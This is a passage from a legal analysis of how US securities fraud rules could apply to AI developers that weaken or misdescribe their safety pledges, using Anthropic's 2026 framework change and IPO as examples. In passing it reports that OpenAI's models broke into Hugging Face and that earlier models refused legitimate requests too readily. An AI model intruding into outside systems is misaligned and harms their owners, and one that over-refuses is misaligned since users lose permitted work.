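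The same false statement that the pledge remains in force could also be of doubtful importance one year and clearly material the next. Once the developer's tests show that its next model has passed the threshold, and the safeguards are still a year away, the chance of a delay under the pledge rises from 20% to nearly 100%. The expected cost of keeping the pledge then rises to almost 8% of the company's value.

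### Evidence that investors care

Anthropic has given investors reasons to treat safety as part of its business. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it made its name by promising to put safety ahead of beating its commercial rivals. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that the company pitched itself to investors as the leader in the market for AI sold to businesses. A bank or hospital that builds a model into its systems has an interest in how carefully the developer tested it, so a loss of trust could reduce sales. A company that has advertised its caution would also struggle to persuade a jury that nobody cared about it.

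However, customers also complain about safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its models in September 2026 partly because earlier versions refused legitimate requests too readily. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake ordinary work for misuse and interrupt it. Customers may want a developer to be careful in general and still prefer a rival whose product refuses less often.

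Legal exposure is easier to connect to a company's value. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. In June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its two most capable models offline, citing a national security threat. Smalera, writing for a marketplace in private company shares, described the episode as a valuation "repriced by a phone call." This suggests investors react when a government cuts off a company's products. They might react less to a change in a voluntary policy, unless they expected it to provoke a government response.

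The most direct evidence of investor concern comes from Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's finances as its elected comptroller. He wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 14 October 2026 and asked the company to pause its initial public offering. Levine also oversees pension funds for city workers, teachers, police officers and firefighters. These funds provide retirement benefits to more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026).

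Levine based much of his argument on Anthropic's and Amodei's own statements. He cited growing concerns about safety and security and noted that Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, as AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reported. Levine thought the same caution should apply to the timing of the share sale. He wanted Anthropic to first address problems that investors would have to evaluate, which Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* lists as the governance, safety and pace of development of its technology.

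Before the offering went ahead, the New York City comptroller also wanted a full and transparent response to the concerns Anthropic had raised, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of his CNBC interview, *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. He warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could hit the share price hard, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

The city's pension funds had only about $7 million invested in Anthropic when Levine wrote. His office expected that amount to grow because the shares would enter stock indexes the funds follow, including the Russell 3000, which covers most of the US market by value. A spokesperson said the funds would then automatically become long-term investors.

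Anthropic contacted Levine within days, according to a social media post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). On 15 October it announced that METR would get employee-level access to assess the risks of its models. 金融界 presents this as a first step in carrying out the company's existing safety promises. Levine repeated his warning in early November, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with the offering on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a separate private sale.

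An investor's lawyer could use the letter to show that the manager of a very large fund regarded AI safety as a financial question. But Levine wrote about safety, governance and pace in general, and his letter does not prove that any particular sentence in a framework was material. He also holds elected office and regularly presses companies on wider issues. In an interview for *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), he said he would use the city's pension assets to press US companies on issues including climate and human rights. In May 2026 he joined two other pension officials in objecting to SpaceX's governance plans before its listing, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026). A developer could argue that Levine's priorities differ from those of an ordinary investor who wants a return.

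An index fund has to buy every stock in its index, so it does not deliberate over whether to buy Anthropic, and it is hard to say which facts would have significance in its deliberations. Courts avoid this problem by asking about a hypothetical reasonable investor instead of the one who is suing. An index fund also owns shares in thousands of other companies that an AI catastrophe could damage, so it may want more caution than someone who owns only the developer's shares. But courts usually consider the investor's interest in the company that made the statement.

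Other pension funds had good reasons to want the sale. Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stood to profit from the AI boom. The offering's success shows that many investors accepted the risks Anthropic had disclosed, including the risk of catastrophe described in its prospectus. Those investors may still have cared about safety and paid more because they trusted the company to manage it. If so, a false statement about how Anthropic managed safety would have been material to them.

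### When investors prefer a weaker promise

Investors may see a promise to delay dangerous models mainly as a threat to revenue. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that are "bad for the bottom line, the stock price will react," and that investors will then have reasons to apply pressure. If he is right, some investors would welcome the company's decision to drop a costly promise.

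In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, with no visible harm to its valuation. Roytburg put the figure at nearly $1 trillion by June, and by October the company was aiming for $2 trillion. These valuations are weak evidence of whether the promise mattered to investors, because fast revenue growth could have hidden a small negative effect. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the previous quarter's, according to people who described an investor meeting to 东方财富网's source.

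There are few measurements of how share prices react to AI safety news. Economists usually estimate this with an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of the news with the movement they would expect based on the wider market. Anthropic had no daily market price before November 2026, and OpenAI is still private. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have long price histories but earn most of their money outside AI, so the effect of a change to their AI frameworks would be hard to detect. Cigna's shares fell by about 3% after Medicare suspended enrollment in its plans, and Massey's fell far more after its mine exploded. But those investors were reacting to an official penalty and a deadly accident, so the losses do not show how a market would price a policy change that had not yet harmed anyone.

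Whether the share price rises or falls matters because a private plaintiff has to prove loss causation. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that investors can't prove it just by showing that a lie made them pay too much, because at the moment of purchase they could sell the share for the same inflated price. The lie causes them a loss only if the price later falls for a reason connected to the lie.

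Suppose an investor buys a share in a listed AI developer for $100. The developer says its pledge to delay dangerous models is in force, but it has secretly abandoned the pledge. When a newspaper reveals this, the price falls to $94 while other AI shares stay level. The investor can argue that the lie caused the $6 loss.

If the price instead rises to $104 because traders expect earlier releases, the investor is $4 better off. Even if the false statement was material and the executives knew it was false, the claim fails because the investor suffered no loss.

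If comparable shares rose by 6% on the same day, an economist might argue that the developer's share should have reached $106, so the news cost the investor $2. That argument would probably not save the claim, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act generally limits damages to the purchase price minus the share's average price over the 90 days after the truth emerges. If that average stays above $100, an investor who bought at $100 recovers nothing.

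Investors who sold before the newspaper report would have a better case. If the stock would have traded at $104 had the truth been known, but the false pledge kept it at $100, a shareholder who sold the day before the report missed out on $4 a share. The plaintiffs in *Basic* had a similar complaint, because they had sold their shares while the company's denials hid good news. A developer that pretends to be more careful than it is could therefore face a lawsuit even if investors would have welcomed the truth. The SEC could also sue if it could show that the false pledge was material, since it does not need to prove loss.

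### Losses that appear after an accident

Investors can still argue their case when the share price does not fall at first. A weaker safety practice may look profitable until an accident exposes both the practice and its cost. Lawyers call this the materialization of a concealed risk, and several courts accept it as a way to prove loss causation if the harm was a foreseeable result of the risk the company hid.

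The theory works only if the developer hid something. An investor who bought after Anthropic publicly dropped its general promise to pause could not easily claim that an accident had revealed the change.

The accident must also result from the hidden practice. If a developer secretly stopped testing whether its model could help make biological weapons, and an employee then stole and sold the model, the missing tests would not have caused the theft. Investors would have a much stronger case if the model helped someone make a weapon in a way that the abandoned tests would probably have detected.

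Measuring the loss is harder still. Suppose the secret change raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1%, and a catastrophe would cut the price of the $100 share to $20. The added risk lowered the share's value by 0.5% of $80, or 40 cents, so a buyer who knew about it, and ignored the pledge's other effects, would have paid about $99.60. If the catastrophe happens, the investor loses $80 and may sue for all of it, but the company will say that its lie inflated the price by only 40 cents.

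*Materialization of Risk in Securities Event-Driven Fraud Class Actions*, by economists at the litigation consultancy Analysis Group, takes a position close to the company's. It argues that using the full price decline would overcompensate investors unless proper disclosure would have made the event perfectly foreseeable. It criticizes the treatment of Massey because it says the court in effect assumed that investors would have anticipated the explosion if the company had been honest about its safety practices. The economic point is sound for an investor who would have bought at a slightly lower price, but one who would have refused to buy at any price can reasonably say that the lie exposed them to the whole loss.

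In the BP case, that difference between investors kept those who bought shares before the Deepwater Horizon explosion from suing as a class. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, upheld that result in 2015. Some of these investors might have bought BP shares even if they had known about the greater risk, and others would not have, so a single measure of loss could not fit them all. Small shareholders usually depend on a class action after a disaster, while large pension funds can afford to sue individually.

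### Goldman Sachs and the problem of generic statements

Class actions under Rule 10b-5 usually depend on a presumption from another part of *Basic*. The price of a share in an efficient market should reflect all important public information, including false information, so the Court allowed judges to presume that everyone who bought at the market price relied on the false statement. Otherwise, each investor would have to prove that they had read the statement, which would make most class actions impractical. Investors in a private developer usually have no such market price to rely on.

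A company can defeat the presumption by showing that its statement had no price impact. Investors often argue that a false statement kept the price from falling, rather than pushing it up. For example, a developer's shares may not move when it falsely announces that it has again followed its safety framework, but the announcement may have prevented the fall that the truth would have caused. Investors usually try to prove this by pointing to the drop in price when the truth came out.

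Goldman Sachs challenged this reasoning in a long dispute with its shareholders. The bank had made broad statements such as "our clients' interests always come first" and described its procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients an investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman's share price fell by about 13% that day. The shareholders argued that the earlier statements had kept the price too high by hiding the bank's conflicts.

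In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a company's statement was when deciding whether it affected the stock price. A price drop after bad news is weaker evidence that the original statement affected the price when the news is much more specific than the statement. The Court's example was a company that says it has faith in its business model and later reports disappointing quarterly earnings. The earnings may lower the price without correcting anything the company said. The Court left Goldman with the burden of persuading the judge that its statements had no price impact, and sent the case back.

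The Second Circuit ordered an end to the class action in August 2023. It held that shareholders can't simply match a specific event that lowered the share price with an earlier statement on the same subject, unless that statement was detailed enough. The court asked what would have happened to the price if Goldman had told the truth in equally general terms. A vague admission that the bank did not always manage its conflicts well would probably have moved the price much less than a detailed fraud accusation from the SEC. Goldman also had evidence that its share price had not reacted to more than thirty earlier news reports about its conflicts.

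A developer could use the same defense after an AI accident. Suppose its shares drop by 15% when one of its models helps criminals shut down a power grid, and investors sue over its statement that it takes catastrophic risk seriously. The accident and the statement concern the same subject, but the size of the drop reflects how bad the accident was, not whether anyone had been paying more for the shares because of the statement. If newspapers had already criticized the developer's safety practices without affecting the price, its lawyers would cite those articles too.

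The defense is much weaker when the developer has made a precise claim, such as that it tested the model for attacks on power grids and blocked every method it found. If investigators then find that it never ran the test, their report directly contradicts the claim. Investors would still have to separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the blackout. But they could ask the realistic question of what the shares would have been worth if the developer had admitted before the release that it had not run the test.

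## When silence or an incomplete reason misleads

A developer may weaken its safety framework without telling an outright lie, by deleting a pledge and saying nothing, or by announcing the change and giving only the reason that sounds best. Neither is automatically fraud. Silence violates Rule 10b-5 only when it makes something the company has said misleading, so whether the developer has broken the rule depends on what else it has told investors.

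### Pure omissions and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a subsidiary that stored fuel and other liquids in large terminals. One of these liquids was No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy fuel that typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

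Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5. It relied on Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies that file regular reports to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Moab argued that Macquarie's silence about the sulfur limit broke Item 303 and was therefore fraud.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 about statements, even when another rule required the company to disclose the information. An investor must identify something the company said and show that the missing fact made it misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

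Moab and the federal government replied that investors know Item 303 requires companies to report all known trends, so a report that leaves one out implies that the trend does not exist. The Court answered that this reasoning would turn every missing required fact into a half-truth and leave the words "statements made" in the rule with no effect. So even if some other law required an AI developer to report changes to its framework, failing to report one would not by itself violate this part of Rule 10b-5.

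The SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements after the ruling, and Congress has made companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file before selling shares to the public. The Court also declined to say what counts as a statement, when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, or whether the other two parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie*, the judges dismissed the pure-omission claims but did not change their analysis of the claims under the Securities Act, which governs public offerings. Still, Bloomberg Government's *Moab Decision Is Securities Fraud Defendants' Surprising Boon* (2025) argues that the decision has helped companies far more than early commentators expected, because it became a significant factor in recent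 dismissals.

For a developer that keeps a change log, as Anthropic does, silence can be hard to distinguish from a half-truth. A log that lists three of four changes is a half-truth if readers reasonably take it to be complete. It is less clear how to treat a log with no entries. The Court defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning, and an investor could argue that a promise to record every change gives meaning to an empty log. The Court rejected a similar argument in Macquarie, but there the expectation came from an SEC rule, whereas here it would come from the company's own statement. No court appears to have decided this question for a document like a safety framework.

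### Statements that become outdated

A safety pledge can also become misleading over time. Mendelsohn and Brush (2015), in *The Duties to Correct and Update*, warn that people often confuse the duty to correct a statement that was false when made with the disputed duty to update one that later events made inaccurate.

Suppose a developer announces in March that an outside laboratory has tested its newest model for hacking ability, then learns in May that the laboratory tested an older model by mistake. Most courts would expect a correction because the announcement was false when made, even though the developer believed it. Now suppose the developer announces in March that it will release no model without such a test, and means it, but its board abandons the rule in May. Because that announcement was true when made, the developer would have to tell investors about the change only if it had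 a duty to update.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, recognizes no duty to update. In a 1995 case against the engine maker Cummins, it distinguished that duty from the duty to correct, which it limited to historical statements that turn out to have been untrue when made. This approach protects a company that spoke honestly and later changed its plans.

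Other appeals courts leave some room for a duty to update. A later Supreme Court petition, summarized by The D&O Diary, listed the First, Second, Third, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits as accepting the duty in narrow circumstances. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, limited the duty in 1997. Investors had complained that the retailer Burlington Coat Factory appeared comfortable with analysts' profit forecasts and did not revise that position. The court held that an ordinary earnings forecast creates no duty to update, according to Casebriefs' *In re Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation*.

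Later that year the same court revived part of a suit against Quaker Oats. Quaker had published a guideline for how much debt it would carry, then arranged to buy the drinks company Snapple with borrowing that would take it well past that guideline. The judges thought a jury could find that Quaker should have told investors once the guideline was no longer reliable. Investors know that profit forecasts become outdated as markets change. A safety pledge is more like Quaker's guideline, because the company sets the policy itself and knows when it has abandoned it.

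The law may be broader still in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The petition to the Supreme Court came from a Ninth Circuit case about a drug company that had publicized encouraging early trial results. Mintz's *Petition for Certiorari Asks Supreme Court to Clarify Whether the Federal Securities Laws Carry a Duty to Update* (2019) describes the issue as whether such a company must report later interim results that eliminate the apparent benefit. The petitioners said the Ninth Circuit had created a third position in the split, but they had an interest in making the disagreement look wide, and the Supreme Court did not take the case.

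Whether a company has a duty to update a statement also depends on the kind of statement. In 2017 a federal court in New York held that companies have no duty to update statements of existing fact that contain nothing forward-looking, according to Simpson Thacher's *Securities Law Alert* (2017). This partly reverses the usual order of risk, in which the statements easiest to prove false are the riskiest. A statement that a laboratory tested a model is among the easiest to prove false, but it does not go out of date because it describes a past event. A promise to pause training is hard to prove false when the company makes it, but investors may keep relying on it for years. Mendelsohn and Brush explain that courts that accept the duty ask whether a statement remains "alive" in the minds of reasonable investors. A promise on a page that a company presents as its current policy fits that description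 well.

The dispute over updating doesn't matter if the developer repeats the pledge after dropping it, because the repeated pledge is a new statement that is false when made.

### Warnings about a risk that has already happened

The leading recent dispute over warnings that something might happen, when it already has, is about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm.

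An academic used a Facebook personality quiz, which about 270,000 people installed, to collect information about them and their friends. In December 2015 The Guardian reported that he had sold some of it to Cambridge Analytica, which used the data of tens of millions of people to profile American voters. Facebook privately asked the firm to delete the data, and the firm claimed that it had. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business," but did not say that such access had already happened. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data, and Facebook's shares fell by nearly 7% on the next trading day.

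The trial court dismissed the claims over these warnings because the misuse was already public knowledge when Facebook published the warnings. The Ninth Circuit said this reasoning "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew," as quoted in The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023). In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the court followed its 2021 decision about Alphabet, Google's parent company, and held that investors can challenge a filing that says a risk "could" occur when it already has. But it upheld the dismissal of claims over Facebook's warnings about security breaches and about the public no longer finding its products "useful, reliable, and trustworthy."

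One of the three judges, Patrick Bumatay, disagreed about the risk warnings. Facebook could defend its wording because it warned of damage to its business, and most of that damage came later. A reader could take the sentence to mean only that any misuse, past or future, might eventually hurt the company. But a reader could also reasonably conclude that no serious misuse had yet been discovered, and the majority thought that was enough for the investors to proceed.

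The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, and the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* supported the investors. But after hearing argument, the justices dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it does not bind courts in the rest of the country.

The trial court took up the remaining issues in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). Facebook argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through warnings buried in a long filing that lawyers had drafted. The judge answered that such filings exist to inform the market, so a false statement in them would misinform it. Facebook also submitted news articles to show that investors already knew about the misuse, but most of them mentioned the data collection only in passing. The judge held that a company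 relying on this defense must show that the truth reached the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to offset its earlier statements. The investors may now pursue their claim that Facebook's executives knew of the original misuse and misled the market about it, though they still have to prove it.

A developer would run the same risk if it warned that competition "could" lead it to relax its safeguards after its board had already voted to relax one.

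### How a reason can be false

A company that explains a decision makes a factual claim about why it acted, and usually a second claim about the subject of that reason. The U.S. Supreme Court developed this idea in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a dispute over the price of a bank.

A company that owned 85% of the bank wanted to buy out the other 2,000 or so shareholders at $42 a share. The bank's directors asked them to vote for the deal and said they had approved it because it offered a "high" value. Doris Sandberg, a shareholder, sued. She alleged that the directors did not believe the value was high and had supported the deal because they thought they would otherwise lose their board seats. Evidence at trial showed that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a continuing business. The jury awarded her $18 a share, the difference between $42 and $60.

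The Supreme Court agreed that the directors' stated reason could be fraudulent. It explained that such statements are "factual in two senses." The directors claimed both that they had acted for the reason they gave and that the price was high. Investors can test both claims against minutes, valuations and testimony. In a business setting, even a vague word such as "high" implies that some facts support it.

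But the Court required proof on both points. A shareholder who shows only that directors had an undisclosed motive has no case if what they said about the subject was accurate. The justices feared that people would otherwise sue over nothing but the "impurities" of a director's "unclean heart." Suppose a developer says it dropped a safety test because the test is unreliable. An investor would have to show that the board acted for another reason and that the test was reliable, or at least that the company gave a misleading picture of its reliability. If the test was unreliable and the board mainly wanted to save money, the claim would probably fail.

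The Court also accepted that a reason can be "misleadingly incomplete." The directors argued that they had disclosed their personal interest by telling shareholders they would keep their seats after the merger. At least one of them admitted in testimony that they could not have expected to keep those seats without supporting the merger. The Court called the disclosure a half-truth. It added that accurate facts elsewhere in a document do not cure a misleading statement if only a financial analyst would notice the contradiction. Sandberg still lost because the majority owner did not need the minority's votes, so the false statement had not caused the merger.

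Many of the reasons a developer gives for a safety decision will be opinions, such as a belief that a change will not make its models more dangerous. The Supreme Court dealt with opinions in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Before selling shares, Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing-home residents, wrote in its registration statement that "we believe" its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too.

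The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead by omission. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will normally assume that the company made a serious legal inquiry, so the statement could mislead them if the company had consulted no lawyer or was ignoring its lawyers' advice. But investors don't expect every known fact to support the opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could leave out the doubts.

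If a developer said "we believe this change will not increase catastrophic risk," most investors would likewise assume that someone had analyzed the question. If nobody had, or if the company's own safety team had reached the opposite conclusion, the statement could be misleading. A single researcher's objection would probably not be enough to make it so. However, Omnicare gives investors no general right to see the analysis. The Court wrote that an investor "cannot just say that the issuer failed to reveal its basis," and must identify a particular missing fact that makes the opinion misleading.

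Virginia Bankshares concerned the rules on proxy statements, the documents companies use to ask shareholders for their votes. Omnicare concerned Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements and does not require proof of intent to deceive. Neither case arose under Rule 10b-5. In March 2016, Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* called Omnicare's application to Rule 10b-5 a critical open question, because a sincere opinion that omits part of its basis is hard to treat as fraud.

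Courts have since applied much of Omnicare's reasoning to Rule 10b-5. The Second Circuit did so in 2016, in a case against the drug maker Sanofi, and the Ninth Circuit did so in 2017, in a case against Align Technology, which makes dental aligners. In Macquarie, the Supreme Court quoted Omnicare to explain what a half-truth is under Rule 10b-5. This makes sense because the omissions clauses in Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 have very similar wording. But Section 11 does not require proof of intent, so an executive who carelessly gives an opinion without checking its basis could expose the company to liability under that section. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor must also prove intent or recklessness.

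The limit on claims about motive should carry over even more easily. In Virginia Bankshares, the Court based this limit partly on Rule 10b-5 cases, and in Omnicare it extended the limit to Section 11. The Court's view that reasons are important to investors may carry over less well, because the Court was discussing shareholders whose directors had asked for their votes and who would naturally want to know why. Someone deciding whether to buy shares in an AI developer may care a great deal that the board dropped a safety pledge but much less about why.

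### One change announced four ways

An invented case shows how these rules apply together. A listed developer has pledged in its safety framework not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's safeguards work. In June the board drops the pledge. The minutes record two reasons of about equal weight. The first is that only two laboratories can do the test, and each needs four months. The second is that the developer would lose about $3 billion in sales to a rival during a four-month delay. The example assumes that the pledge was material and that the executives knew all of this.

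| What the developer does | Likely result under Rule 10b-5 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the pledge silently and keeps advertising the framework | Actionable | Advertising too vague to imply that the pledge survives |
| Announces the change without a reason | Not actionable | A misleading label, such as "minor clarification" |
| Cites the shortage of laboratories and omits the lost sales | Usually not actionable | Wording that rules out a commercial motive or implies the pledge will return |
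| Gives both reasons | Not actionable | False facts within the explanation |

Suppose that after the silent deletion, the chief executive tells investors that "we release every high-risk model under our published safety framework." This is literally true, since the published version no longer contains the pledge. But it is a half-truth, because investors who know the old version will assume that outside testing continues, and the chief executive has given them no reason to think otherwise.

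The developer's best defense would be that anyone could have read the new version. This might work if journalists had noticed the deletion and reported it prominently. Researchers and campaigners watch these documents closely, so the deletion of a well-known pledge is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. If nobody had noticed, a missing sentence in a long document would do even less to inform the market than the articles in Facebook's case.

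The claim would be much weaker if the chief executive had spoken only of an "industry-leading commitment to safety," which is puffery and does not suggest that any particular pledge is still in force. If the company had taken down the framework and never mentioned it again, this would be a pure omission, and the investor would have to argue that the company had a duty to update its earlier statements. That argument would fail in the Seventh Circuit but might succeed in the Third. A developer that wants to drop a pledge without announcing it can therefore reduce its legal risk by not mentioning the framework at all, but it then loses the commercial benefit of advertising it.

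A company that announces a change to its safety policy without giving reasons avoids most of the risk of misleading investors. Investors know what has changed and can ask why, or sell. The company has said nothing about its motives, so it has made no statement about them that the omission could make misleading. The main risk is how it describes the change. If it calls the end of outside testing a "minor clarification," or assures investors that its safety standards are unchanged, the description may be misleading even though the new policy's text is accurate.

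The hardest case is a reason that is true but incomplete. Suppose the developer announces that it is dropping the pledge "because too few laboratories can perform the test." The shortage is real, and it was part of why the board acted. The investor can complain only that the company left out the $3 billion. Under Virginia Bankshares, an undisclosed motive is not enough by itself to establish liability. Most investors would also guess that a company loses sales when it delays a product, so disclosing the motive may have told them little new.

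But a reason can imply something about the future. Investors who hear that the problem is a shortage of laboratories may expect the pledge to return when more laboratories open. If the minutes show that the board had decided never to restore the pledge because doing so would reduce sales, the company has misled them about its plans as well as its motives. An investor would have a similar argument if the company had called the shortage its only reason, and a stronger one if it had claimed that commercial considerations played no part.

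Even then, investors could have trouble recovering damages. They learned in June that the pledge was gone, and the share price would already have reacted. To recover a loss under Rule 10b-5, they would normally need to show that the price fell again when the commercial reason came out. That might happen if customers who had believed the shortage was the reason canceled their contracts after learning about the sales. News that the company wanted more revenue would probably have little effect on its own.

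A developer that gives both reasons is safe as long as they are true. It need not list every consideration the directors raised, for much the same reason that, under Omnicare, a company could leave out one junior lawyer's doubts. But a fuller explanation contains more facts that could be wrong. If the laboratories needed only three weeks, the four-month figure would be false, and an investor could challenge it if it was important enough.

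An honest explanation also does not erase earlier lies. Suppose the board privately decided in April to drop a safety pledge, but the company told investors in May that the pledge was permanent. Even if the company announced the change in June with a full explanation, the announcement would help investors who bought shares in May show that the statement was false. A fall in the share price that day would help them show loss causation.

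Rule 10b-5 gives a developer an incentive to disclose that it has weakened a commitment, especially if it keeps promoting its framework. The rule does not require the developer to explain why it made the change, but any reason it chooses to give must be honest.

### The reasons Anthropic gave in 2026

Anthropic published its revised framework in February 2026 and explained the main change in the introduction, so it did not delete its pledge silently. The remaining issue is whether the reasons it gave were false or misleadingly incomplete, and the published documents do not show that they were.

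Anthropic's central argument was that a careful developer could make the world less safe by pausing while less careful rivals continued. To challenge this under Virginia Bankshares, an investor would need evidence both that Anthropic's leaders did not act on that view and that what they said about the subject was false or misleading. The second would be hard to prove because the argument is mostly a prediction about how an industry would behave, and Anthropic phrased it cautiously, writing that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe." The change also helped Anthropic compete, but that does not show that the argument was insincere.

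The explanation does contain some factual claims. Anthropic stated that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. This is the opposite of Facebook's alleged mistake, since Anthropic said plainly that the risk was still hypothetical. The statement would be a problem only if Anthropic knew the situation already existed. Anthropic also said it no longer specified detailed lists of safeguards for future models because it had found them "overly rigid." An investor might reasonably read this as a conclusion from experience, and Anthropic had by then worked under such a system for more than two years.

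A skeptic would ask whether Anthropic left out a commercial reason. It described competition as a danger to the world but did not name its own revenue as a reason for dropping the promise to pause. Elsewhere in the document, it acknowledged that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities." The document does not establish whether a wish to protect revenue influenced the decision. If it did, the omission would resemble the invented developer's silence about its $3 billion. But the omission would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because Anthropic had put competition at the center of its explanation, one of its executives had made the same point to a magazine, and investors knew that the company sold access to its models.

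Anthropic's account of its old policy is also slightly incomplete. The company wrote that the previous framework committed it to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same," but it left out the old footnote about less careful rivals. A reader who saw only the new document would think the old promise was firmer than it was, and so might overestimate what Anthropic was giving up. An investor would struggle to base a claim on this, because the old text was public and the omission makes the change look larger.

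Anthropic gave no reason for dropping nuclear and radiological risks from its list of dangers. Readers might have found an explanation useful, but Rule 10b-5 did not require one. Anyone could see the change by comparing the two lists, and Anthropic had not said anything about its reasons that was misleading without a fuller explanation.

In the same document, Anthropic promised to "strive to avoid" lowering the goals in its published safety roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them." The word "strive" makes this promise hard to enforce. But investors would have a serious claim if Anthropic replaced a security goal with an easier one and told them the original had become unnecessary, when its internal records showed that the goal was still necessary and the company had simply failed to meet it.

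## Developers that raise money privately

Anthropic and OpenAI were private when they revised their safety frameworks in 2025 and early 2026. Rule 10b-5 applied to every share they sold, but their investors lacked several legal advantages that investors in listed companies have.

### Which private sales the rule covers

Congress chose to include private companies in section 10(b). An early draft covered only securities registered on a national exchange, but Congress later extended it to any security "not so registered" (Winship, 2020, *Private Company Fraud*). A misleading pitch to three venture funds can therefore break the rule, just as a misleading statement to the whole stock market can (Nisli, 2026).

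In a funding round, a developer sells new shares to venture capital funds, other companies or wealthy individuals. The rule covers the statements the developer makes to persuade them to invest, whether in a slide deck, a meeting or a published policy it sends them.

Whether employees can sue over their shares depends partly on how they got them. An engineer who accepts a lower salary in return for shares is exchanging work for them, and in 1985 the Second Circuit treated a bargain of that kind as a sale. Many employees instead receive stock options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) cites decisions by a federal court in New Jersey that employees who had only received options had not bought or sold anything and so could not sue. An employee who pays to exercise an option has a better claim, because they have bought shares.

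The rule also covers a company that buys back its own shares. The SEC wrote the rule in the early 1940s because an executive was buying out his company's shareholders. He told them business was bad when he knew earnings were about to quadruple.

A developer that buys back its own shares can commit fraud by staying silent. Most courts apply insider trading law to companies that trade in their own shares, so the developer must disclose important confidential information or not trade. Suppose its board votes on 1 March to drop a safety pledge, buys shares from employees at $100 on 10 March, and announces the vote two weeks later. If investors then value the shares at $110 because they expect earlier releases, the employees have missed out on $10 a share. The developer could be liable even if it never mentioned the pledge to them. The Supreme Court's Macquarie decision would not necessarily protect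 it, because the decision concerned only the part of Rule 10b-5 about statements.

The SEC made a similar allegation in 2011 against Stiefel Labs, a family-owned company. According to Pollman, the agency said Stiefel had bought back employees' shares at a misleadingly low valuation while its chief executive knew the company was negotiating a sale to the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. In a separate lawsuit, a jury awarded one former employee about $1.5 million, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the award in 2014.

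### What private investors go without

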